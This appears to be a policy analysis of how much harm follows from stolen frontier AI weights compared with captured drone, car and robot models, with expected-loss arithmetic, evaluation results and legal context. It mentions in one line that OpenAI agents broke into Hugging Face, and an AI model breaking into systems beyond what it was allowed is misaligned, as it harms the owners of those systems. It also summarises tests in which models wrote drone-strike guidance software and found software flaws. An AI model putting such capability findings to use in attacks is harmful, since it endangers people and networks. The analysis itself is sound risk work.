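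A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

Hacking ability is a strong reason to worry about theft because a few months' lead can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. If the best open-weight model is roughly as capable as Sol, a thief who steals Astra gains the ability to break into a whole class of networks. That ability loses value as companies strengthen their defences, which they can do with the same models. AISI describes the period before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A theft would shorten that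 time, perhaps without the defenders knowing.

A stolen frontier model also makes further thefts more likely. RAND's experts judged what different attackers could do in a 2024 report, before a model could work through a hardened network for $168. A criminal group with such a model could attempt operations that used to require a skilled team, including an attack on another AI laboratory. The group would still have trouble with defences that don't depend on software, such as guards, staff vetting and a disconnected network.

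### Biology

A thief's gain in biology is harder to estimate because a user may be unable to carry out a laboratory procedure that the model describes. The right way to measure it is an uplift study, in which two groups attempt the same task and only one has the model being tested. To measure the gain from a theft, the other group should have the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A comparison with people who have only a search engine would overstate the gain, because it would include help that anyone can get from a model they can download.

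In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked well, but further training might undo it. Someone who steals weights can do that training, so even a laboratory that leaves dangerous biology out of a model can't rely on it staying out. A second AISI study that month tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a stolen general-purpose model could help a thief get round restrictions on specialised biological tools.

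Neither study measures whether a thief could make a weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill. The lack of these probably stops most groups. But even a small increase in the chance of success could matter because the harm might be so large. If a stolen model raised one group's chance of causing a million deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the theft would add 100 expected deaths. Those probabilities are invented, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the increase, which nobody knows well. If the increase were a hundred times smaller, the theft would add one expected death.

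### Weapons software

The evidence on weapons software is more direct. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. In the guidance test, each launch began about 100 metres above the ground and 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road. The software received a box marking the vehicle in the first camera frame, then had to follow it and steer the drone into it without satellite navigation. After each launch, the model saw the result and could revise its code. Each model got five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all.

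Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of launches. Its hit rate dropped to 47% when the car was moving at road speed and to 8% when the car was drab. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Over all 540 launches, Opus 5 hit the target 20% of the time, Mythos Preview 13% and Mythos 5 10%.

Anthropic ran the same tests on the open-weight Kimi K3. The table includes a second test, in which the drone had to drop a payload within 5 metres of a target. The last column divides K3's success rate by Opus 5's to show how much of Opus 5's ability is already available as a free download.

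| Task | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Share already free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, parked bright car | 80% | 15% | 19% |
| Guidance, car at road speed | 47% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Guidance, all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Payload drop, stationary target | almost 100% | 83% | about 83% |
| Payload drop, slowly moving target | 76% | 53% | 70% |

By this measure, a stolen Opus 5 would add a lot for guidance and little for dropping things on a stationary target. But for guidance, an armed group might have a better substitute than Kimi K3 in the cheap Ukrainian modules, which already do this job in combat. A group that can buy the modules gains little from a model that writes the same software less reliably. The stolen model would be more useful for designs that nobody sells, such as the Yemeni cell's rocket.

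Anthropic considers its results a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without the internet, ready-made software or much human help. But a simulation leaves out many of the problems that ruin real test flights. Anthropic did not test whether models could manufacture anything, and it expects materials and equipment to remain a constraint.

The models wrote their own vision code, and none used a trained detector or a ready-made tracker. They failed most at following a vehicle that blends into its surroundings, which is what a good embedded model does best. Anthropic notes that some real weapons have a dedicated tracking module, which would remove this problem. A group with both a stolen frontier model and a captured detector might therefore do better than a group with only one of them.

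A frontier model can help people build embedded models. It can write the software that turns a detector's boxes into steering commands, and it can help label images and write the training code, though it can't supply footage from the front. Embedded models can't help anyone build a frontier model, so an organisation that captured every drone detector in Ukraine would need as many chips and as much text and expertise to train a language model as it did before.

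### Open-weight models and distillation

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier on The Last Ones. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the large jumps closed models made in spring 2026, and it warns against applying the result to other abilities.

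The gap varies widely between tasks. When Anthropic had models work out where photographs were taken, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km and Kimi K3's was 385 km. When the models had to find people's homes from social media posts, the errors were 20 km and 26 km. A thief who wanted to locate people from photographs would therefore gain much more from Mythos Preview's weights than one who had only their posts.

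The lag also limits how long the gain lasts. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match its hacking ability between March and June 2027, and most of the benefit of stealing it will end then. If they close the gap at a steady rate,

total gain = ½ × advantage at release × (months left)² ÷ lag.

With a six-month lag, a thief who takes the model on release day gains the equivalent of three months of the full advantage. A thief who takes it three months later gains the equivalent of 0.75 months. The gap actually closes in jumps, whenever a developer publishes a new model. A thief who takes the model before release has the advantage for longer than the formula implies. The formula also holds only if developers keep publishing their best weights, and a government could stop them.

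Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can copy some of a frontier model's ability without its weights. RAND lists it among 38 ways to steal a model, and a US advisory on distillation named six Chinese firms in September 2026. It may also be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw that let researchers move reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer, from one OpenAI model to another. A model can learn more from traces than from answers alone because traces include the steps.

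Benefiting from distillation on this scale requires a capable model of one's own and many chips, so a ransomware gang is unlikely to try it. The gang may still benefit by downloading an open-weight model whose developer used distillation, but the measured lag already includes that benefit. Reducing the thief's gain once for open-weight models and again for distillation therefore counts part of the same effect twice. The second reduction makes sense only if the thief is a developer that keeps its distilled models private.

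### The hardware a thief needs

A model the size of Kimi K2 takes up 2 TB, which is too much for any single chip. Eleven chips with 192 GB of memory each would just hold the weights, and 16 would leave room for the calculations. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month.

That much hardware can do a lot of work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. For Kimi K2, at two operations per active parameter, that comes to

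2 × 32 billion × 100 million = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If each chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips finish in about 67 minutes, at a cost of about $71. Chips often run slower than this when a model generates text, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If that made the work ten times slower, an attempt would cost about $710. AISI put the cost of a run this long at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. A closed frontier model may be several times larger and cost several times more to run.

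The need for hardware therefore does little to stop a criminal group that wants to run one copy. The group may have more trouble finding someone who can get an unfamiliar model to work, since the stolen files may not include the developer's software for running it. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a state that wants to run thousands of copies. A thousand sets of 16 chips would cost $46 million a month to rent, and a state under export controls might not be able to get 16,000 suitable chips at any price.

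### Which thieves gain most

An armed group that wants better drones would probably gain little from stolen frontier weights, since it may be able to buy guidance modules. A group like the Yemeni cell, which wanted engineering help that Claude's safeguards often blocked, would gain more.

A ransomware gang has more to gain. It could run a stolen model on rented chips and attack networks that an open-weight model can't get into. Its advantage would last only months, but the victims' losses would outlast it. The gang would be more dangerous if it sold or published the weights, because other gangs could then use them. A state would be less likely to publish them, since that would end its own advantage.

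Intelligence agencies already employ skilled hackers, so a stolen model would mainly let them attack more targets at once, and how many more would depend on the chips they have to run it. An agency could also train the model further on secret material that it would never send to a foreign company.

States with strong AI companies of their own have the best substitutes for stolen weights. Judging by the evidence about hacking, a theft might move those companies forward by four to seven months. How much that matters depends on how close AI is to doing AI research. If AI only writes code a little faster, the thief's gain soon runs out. If it can carry out most of the research, a stolen copy could help build its own successor, and the thief might keep the gain or extend it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a laboratory approaching that point as a primary reason for SL5. The thief would still need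 enough chips to run the research, so a state with plenty of chips and slightly weaker models would gain more than one with few chips and much weaker models.

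## Comparing the two losses on one scale

Armies regularly lose drones with detectors inside them, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder has stolen a frontier model from a laboratory. The theft of a frontier model therefore has to be much worse than a capture to deserve the same attention.

The table applies the four factors of expected loss to both cases and to a car's driving network. It also shows the worst plausible outcome and whether the owner can undo the loss. "Measured" means a published test bears directly on the entry, and "judged" means the entry is inferred from weaker evidence.

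| | Drone's detector | Car's driving network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss in a year | Close to 1 for a widely used drone with readable files (judged) | High that someone reads it, much lower that they mean harm (judged) | Perhaps a few per cent per laboratory (judged) |
| Marginal gain | 14 to 20 more vehicles hidden per 100 (measured, on screen only); usually small for someone copying it (judged) | Small (judged) | Hacking ability four to seven months ahead of free models (measured); biology unknown (judged) |
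| Reach | Every drone with the same version (judged) | Every car with the same software that passes an altered sign (judged) | Any network or project the thief chooses (judged) |
| Duration | Weeks, or years for stored weapons (judged) | Until the maker updates the cars (judged) | Four to seven months for hacking (measured); longer if the model helps build its successor (judged) |
| Worst plausible outcome | An army's drones fail during an offensive (judged) | Several fatal crashes (judged) | An attack that kills a very large number of people (judged) |
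| Can the owner undo it? | Mostly, by replacing the model (judged) | Mostly, by updating the software (judged) | No, because it can't recall the copies (judged) |

The two losses differ most clearly in probability. In August 2026 Ukraine sent almost 800 drones against Russian targets in a single attack, according to Nick Turse's introduction to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026), and Russia claimed to have shot down most of them. Many of those drones may have carried no AI, but an army that loses so many machines can't rely on luck to keep a model secret.

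The laboratories' record is too short to establish that theft is rare. Suppose five laboratories have each gone four years without a theft, for a total of 20 laboratory-years. If the true risk were 14% per laboratory per year, the chance of no thefts in that time would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The record makes a risk above 14% unlikely, but it fits a risk of 10% quite well and 0.1% even better. This calculation assumes that every theft becomes known.

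### A worked example

To compare the two losses, an assessor has to measure them in the same unit. The example uses dollars, and most of its inputs are invented.

Suppose an army's drones make 100 approaches a week to disguised enemy trucks, and capturing the detector lets the enemy save 20 more trucks than it otherwise would. If a truck and its load are worth $100,000, the marginal gain is $20,000 per approach. The army replaces its model every eight weeks and the disguise works for four of them, or 26 weeks a year. If the enemy is certain to get a readable copy of each version,

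expected loss = 1 × $20,000 × 100 approaches a week × 26 weeks = $52 million a year.

For the frontier model, suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year. The thief breaks into 1,000 companies that a free model couldn't have got into, and each loses an average of $100,000 a week until free models catch up after 26 weeks. Then

expected loss = 0.05 × $100,000 × 1,000 companies × 26 weeks = $130 million a year.

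For the car, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker gets the driving network and alters 100 road signs. If having the network lets the attacker do $1,000 more damage per sign per week for 20 weeks, the expected loss is 0.1 × $1,000 × 100 × 20, or $200,000 a year.

The frontier theft itself would cost $2.6 billion. That is not an extreme figure, since the US government estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. The $52 million is a loss to the army that flies the drones, though the people whose trucks survive would count it as a gain.

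In this example a theft does 50 times as much damage as a year of captures. The expected losses are equal when

probability of theft = probability of capture × loss from captures ÷ loss from theft = 1 × $52 million ÷ $2.6 billion = 2%.

The frontier model is a larger concern than the detector only if the chance of its theft is above 2% a year. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, a theft would have to cost $52 billion to matter as much as the captures.

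### Which input decides the result

Because the expression multiplies its inputs, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the result tenfold. Dividing the frontier model's probability, marginal gain, reach or duration by ten cuts its expected loss to $13 million, a quarter of the detector's. Multiplying any of them by ten raises it to $1.3 billion, 25 times the detector's. Multiplying the detector's gain, reach or duration by ten raises its expected loss to $520 million, four times the frontier model's. The detector's probability is already 1, so it can only fall, which would put the detector's expected loss further below the frontier model's.

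Seven of the eight inputs can each reverse the ranking on their own. In practice, the input whose estimate could be furthest from its true value determines the result. The ranges below are judgements, and each row changes only one input.

| Frontier input | Plausible range | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of theft | 0.5% to 50% | $13 million to $1.3 billion |
| Marginal gain per company per week | $1,000 to $10 million | $1.3 million to $13 billion |
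| Reach | 100 to 10,000 companies | $13 million to $1.3 billion |
| Duration | 5 weeks to 5 years | $25 million to $1.3 billion |

Marginal gain has the widest range. It would be close to zero if a free model could do nearly the same work, and enormous if the stolen model could disable power grids or hospitals.

The example also leaves out biology. In the earlier illustration, a stolen model raised one group's chance of causing a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, which added 100 expected deaths. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the loss would be $1 billion per theft, or $50 million a year if the annual chance of theft is 5%. That alone nearly equals the detector's expected loss. If the model raised the group's chance by a hundredth as much, the figure would be $500,000 a year. Better evidence on how much a stolen model raises that chance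 would therefore help the comparison more than a more exact count of captured drones.

### When an average hides a catastrophe

Over ten years, the captures in the example would cost about $520 million, and the actual total would probably be fairly close to that. The frontier model's expected loss would be $1.3 billion, but the chance of no theft in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the most likely loss is zero. A government would probably see no theft whether or not it paid for better security, so one that paid might conclude that it had wasted its money.

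Small, frequent losses also give the owner a chance to learn. An army whose drones keep missing trucks can find out why and change the detector. If a stolen model contributed to a pandemic, governments might learn from it, but only after many people had died.

An assessor can still use the average loss. That makes sense for an insurer with many unrelated risks of similar size, because good and bad results tend to even out. It makes less sense when one loss could exceed all the others combined.

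Another option is to give large losses extra weight by raising each loss to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, for example, the theft would count about 354 times (50¹·⁵) as much as a year of captures, and the break-even probability would fall from 2% to about 0.3%. The power expresses how much worse the assessor thinks one huge loss is than many small ones, so no experiment can determine it.

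Planning for the worst case avoids that choice by ignoring probability, but then anyone can win the argument by imagining a worse disaster.

A ceiling on risk is probably more practical. The assessor defines a catastrophe, decides what annual chance of it is acceptable, and pays for whatever security keeps the risk below that level. Ordinary expected values can guide the remaining spending. California's law on frontier models offers one possible definition of a catastrophe. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises the law's "catastrophic risks" as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The theft in the example would meet the financial threshold if a court treated it as one incident. The Molniya strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would fall far below both thresholds.

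A ceiling still requires an estimate, but of the chance of a theft rather than its cost. Someone who can't say whether a theft would cost $3 billion or $300 billion may still be able to judge whether a laboratory's defences keep that chance below 1 in 1,000.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models need special rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That figure was still in the text as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold.

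Experts and EU governments have pressed the Commission to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

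California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher. According to the law firm Steptoe, its rules for large frontier developers apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million the year before. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The law is partly meant to generate evidence about AI risks, which might eventually replace some of the judgments in the table with measurements.

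New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. Congress could still override them. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

The United States also briefly controlled exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of chips and some model weights. The weight control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The exemption for weaker closed models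 is close to a test of marginal gain, since a foreign buyer gains little from a closed model when a better one is free.

The control never had practical effect. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the original rule was therefore still legally in effect.

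On 19 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule's regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights is no longer in force and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The new rule restricts computing power instead. Among other things, it requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's B200, a chip with about 192 GB of memory, scores about 36,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 330 B200s. At 16 chips per copy, they could run about 20 copies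 of a model the size of Kimi K2. The rule could make it harder for a state to run a stolen model on a large scale abroad, but it would hardly affect a gang that needs one copy.

| Rule | Training threshold | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| US export control on closed weights | 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced, rescinded in November |

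Embedded detectors fall far below all of these thresholds. Someone could train the smallest YOLO26 model five million times before using 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission also says that the AI Act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption's wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems used for those purposes "with or without modification", so an attack drone is exempt even if it uses a commercial detector.

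Other laws apply to these machines. Vehicle safety law governs cars, and US arms export rules cover weapons and the software made for them. The export rules can keep a sensitive drone out of a country where an enemy is likely to capture it, but they have no effect on an enemy that has already shot one down.

### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Training compute clearly separates the two kinds of model. Even the largest YOLO26 detector took seven orders of magnitude less compute to train than Grok 4, so regulators who only want to find models that can do many kinds of work could set a threshold almost anywhere in that gap and exclude detectors.

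Training compute is a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is. The detector in the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. The number of people guided weapons kill depends on their warheads, their targets and how many their owner launches, none of which affects training compute.

Compute is also an unreliable guide when comparing language models with each other. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for 2012 to 2023, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²³ three years later. A model well below the EU's threshold can therefore match the ones that worried legislators when they set it. But the frontier has moved up too, so the threshold also catches models that are nowhere near the most capable.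 A regulator that wants to track the frontier would raise the threshold, since tens of models now pass it, as Bertuzzi points out, while one that wants to track a fixed level of danger would lower it to account for the gain in efficiency.

The larger problem with using training compute to judge a theft is that it doesn't account for substitutes, the other models a thief could use instead. The withdrawn export control handled this better than a compute threshold alone because it compared closed models with free ones. Training compute is a reasonable first filter for deciding which weights to examine if someone then tests what the model adds beyond its substitutes.

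### The dispute over priorities

RAND's report on securing frontier model weights makes one of the clearest cases for concentrating on them. It calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. It argues that if AI quickly becomes more capable, adequate security will require much more investment than laboratories seem likely to make by default, and that this investment needs to start immediately. The report covers only models whose weights are critical to secure, and it gives risk to public safety as one reason for calling a model critical. A detector that its owner replaces every few weeks would rarely count as critical.

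Campaigners against autonomous weapons focus first on the people these weapons have already killed or may soon kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants binding rules.

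In the introduction to Gordon's essay, Turse cites the three deaths in July as a sign that the arms race is about to get worse. Turse also describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night, and warns that guidance errors could endanger passengers and airport staff.

These harms come from using the weapons, not from losing their models. If Russia had encrypted the Molniya's files perfectly, the drone would still have killed three people, and Ukrainian officials would have known less about what it was looking for. Keeping an autonomous weapon's weights secret does not make the people it is aimed at any safer. The campaigners' evidence therefore supports limits on use, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on keeping the models secret.

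The need to protect frontier weights is also not a reason to delay action on autonomous weapons. The two sides are mostly asking governments for different things: better security at laboratories and a treaty on weapons. They compete for ministers' time and public attention, but negotiating a treaty does not take security engineers away from laboratories. Gordon's essay covers both dangers, and opens with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

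The claims conflict when someone has to divide one security budget. A defence ministry might have to choose between paying for encryption on its drones and helping a national laboratory guard its servers. Deaths caused by autonomous weapons are relevant to that choice only if losing the model would lead to more deaths.

### Dividing protective effort

The larger expected loss doesn't automatically deserve the next dollar. What matters is how much a measure reduces the loss for its cost:

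saving = fall in probability × loss if it happens.

Suppose encrypting the drones costs $2 million a year and cuts the enemy's chance of getting a readable copy from 100% to 40%. That saves 0.6 × $52 million, or about $31 million. Suppose also that a laboratory spends $25 million a year on stricter controls and cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. That saves 0.02 × $2.6 billion, or $52 million. The encryption saves about $16 for every dollar spent and the laboratory's controls save about $2, even though the frontier model is the larger risk.

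Once the army has encrypted its drones, the detector's remaining expected loss is about $21 million a year, compared with $78 million for the frontier model, and faster updates could cut the detector's loss further. Most of the money left after paying for the cheap measures should therefore go to the laboratory, and an even larger share if the assessor gives catastrophes extra weight.

The two models also need different protection. An army can accept that it will lose detectors and plan to replace them quickly. A laboratory can't undo a theft by replacing its model, so it has to keep the thief from leaving with the weights. Secrecy is worth little to a carmaker with an expected loss of $200,000 a year. It would do better to make updates easy and to respond quickly when researchers report a weakness.

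It also matters who bears the loss. An army whose drones miss their targets bears the loss itself, so it already has a strong reason to protect or replace the detector. In the frontier example, 1,000 companies together lose $2.6 billion but have no say in how the laboratory guards its servers. A laboratory that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, so public money and binding rules can do more good in securing laboratories than in securing drones.

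## Checking for cases where a captured machine matters more

The frontier model ranked as the larger risk partly because of four assumptions: an attacker has to alter road signs one at a time, a machine carries a small model for a single job, frontier weights stay in guarded data centres, and a captured machine gives its captor no way to reach anything else. Any of these can be wrong for a particular machine, so an assessor should check them before relying on the ranking.

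### One weakness in a whole fleet

Cars that run the same software have the same weights, so a scene that fools one will probably fool the others. Someone could buy a car, experiment on it in private and learn how to cause the same mistake in thousands more. There seems to be no public record of anyone doing this to a fleet, but recalls show how many cars one ordinary fault can affect.

The clearest examples come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that appeared after Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software had wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way. All 3,067 cars with that version of the software had the fault,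 which led to 12 known traffic citations and no collisions.

Because of a second fault, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way on the same day, 18 May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Some may have failed to recognise the construction zone, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

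| Fault | First known event | Last car updated | Total time | Installing the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks | 12 days |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 weeks | 13 days |

Finding the fault and preparing a fix took most of the time, but a maker can limit the harm before the fix is ready. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the construction lanes. In another recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA records that every affected car had received new maps and weather limits by 20 April 2026, while Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

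An update may also fix only part of a weakness. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, months after the June fix. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Two recalls followed within days, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). They covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

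These faults showed up when cars happened to meet the wrong situation. An attacker could create that situation on purpose, so a rare fault could become frequent. Suppose an attacker sets up a misleading scene at 10 places, 50 cars from the fleet pass each place every day, and a fifth of them make the mistake. The fleet would then make 100 mistakes a day, which adds up to 200 if the maker restricts the cars after two days, or 5,600 if nothing changes until an update arrives after eight weeks. How quickly a maker notices a problem can therefore matter more than how quickly it updates its cars.

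Fleets are growing quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo recall that covered 1,212 systems with software from before November 2024. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. With a larger fleet, more cars would pass each misleading scene, but more would also report the problem, so the maker might notice it sooner.

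Waymo owns all its cars, which makes it hard for an outsider to get one to study, but Tesla sells its cars to the public. 3.2 million Teslas have Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a human has to supervise, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The US regulator estimates that Tesla's own robotaxi fleet has about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

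The 3.2 million cars don't all have the same weights, because they span many model years and several generations of computer. Outsiders also have trouble telling which version a car has. In June 2024 Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is blinding the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents under investigation.

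A shared weakness alone is unlikely to change the ranking. In the earlier worked example, the car's expected loss was $200,000 a year and the frontier model's was $130 million, 650 times as much. To close that gap, an attacker would have to alter 65,000 signs instead of 100. The ranking could change if the attacker didn't have to visit each place, for example because the trigger was a picture that other people put up across a country. An assessor should therefore ask whether one person could cause the same error in many cars at once, and how many hours the maker would need to switch off the affected function everywhere.

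### Larger models on robots

A vision-language-action model is much more flexible than a drone's detector. It turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements of a robot's arms and hands. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* describes a 2025 model of this kind that runs entirely on the robot. The main network interprets the scene and selects an action, and a smaller one converts that action into movement. The whole cycle takes 250 milliseconds.

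Copying such a model could be more useful than copying a drone's detector, because developers design robot models to work on different machines. The 2025 model could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, according to The Robot Report. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released a successor, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. A thief with a different robot might therefore get a copy working in days.

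A robot may not carry every model it uses, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a movement model, a lightweight version of it that runs on the robot, and a separate model for reasoning and planning, which Google offers through its online services. Someone who captured a robot set up this way would get the lightweight movement model but could lose access to the planning model as soon as Google closed the account.

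#### What fits in a robot's memory

Robot computers now have room for much larger models than most robots use. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the successor to the Jetson Orin found in the Molniya, has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 watts, according to Nvidia. The largest model it can hold is

parameters = memory available for weights × 8 ÷ bits per weight.

If the weights can use 70% of the memory, or about 90 GB, the results are as follows.

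| Bits per weight | Largest model on Jetson Thor |
|---|---|
| 16 | 45 billion parameters |
| 8 | 90 billion |
| 4 | 179 billion |

These figures agree with Nvidia's guidance that a model with 70 billion parameters is too large at 16 bits per weight but fits at 8, and that more than 175 billion parameters fit at 4. Rounding the weights to 8 bits often reduces accuracy by less than 1%. Even at 4 bits, the largest model that fits has about a sixteenth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

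A model that fits in memory may still be too slow. To produce each token, the computer has to read every active weight from memory, and Jetson Thor can read about 273 GB a second. A model that uses all of its 175 billion weights for each token takes up 87.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so reading them once takes about a third of a second. At roughly three tokens a second, the model could work slowly through a plan, but it would be too slow for a robot that has to choose its next movement every 250 milliseconds.

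Models that activate only some of their parameters run faster. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion for each token, so the computer reads about 6 GB per token and could produce up to 45 tokens a second. Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron 3 Super* lists the model's size as about 60 GB at 4 bits, which leaves plenty of memory for other software.

Robots at work often carry far smaller models. The Moxi robot delivers medicines and samples in hospitals. Nvidia reports that its maker, Diligent Robotics, distilled a large model down to about 90 million parameters so that it could run on an older Jetson board. At 2 bytes each, those weights take up about 180 MB, which is more than the biggest YOLO26 detector but closer in size to that detector than to a frontier model.

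#### Whether the weights are already public

A captor gains almost nothing from a robot that runs Nemotron 3 Super, because anyone can download the model without an account. The same is true of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Jetson AI Lab's *GPT OSS 120B* explains how to run it on Jetson Thor. Some models made for robots are public too. The American company Physical Intelligence released the weights of its π0 model in February 2025, and Nvidia has published its GR00T N1.5 model.

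Many closed robot models also start from open ones. The robot maker Figure said in 2025 that its Helix model, which runs on the robot, combined an open-weight model of 7 billion parameters with a much smaller network for fast movement. Someone who copied Helix from a captured robot would gain Figure's additional training, but could already have downloaded the open-weight model. That training may still be valuable because it comes from recordings of people operating real robots, which are much scarcer than text.

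Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is the stronger candidate for an exception because Google has not published its weights. But a stolen copy would mostly help a rival robot maker. It would be unlikely to help anyone break into networks, and nobody has shown that it would enable serious violence that cheaper machines couldn't. An assessor could measure the gain by testing the onboard model and the best free one on the same robot and tasks, with the same few hours of training data. If the free model does nearly as well, the capture matters little, even if the onboard model is very large.

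### Frontier weights outside the developer's data centres

If an army put a closed frontier model on a truck or ship, an enemy could steal the model by capturing the vehicle. This would have the same consequences as any other theft of a frontier model, but its likelihood would depend on the fighting as well as on the laboratory's security.

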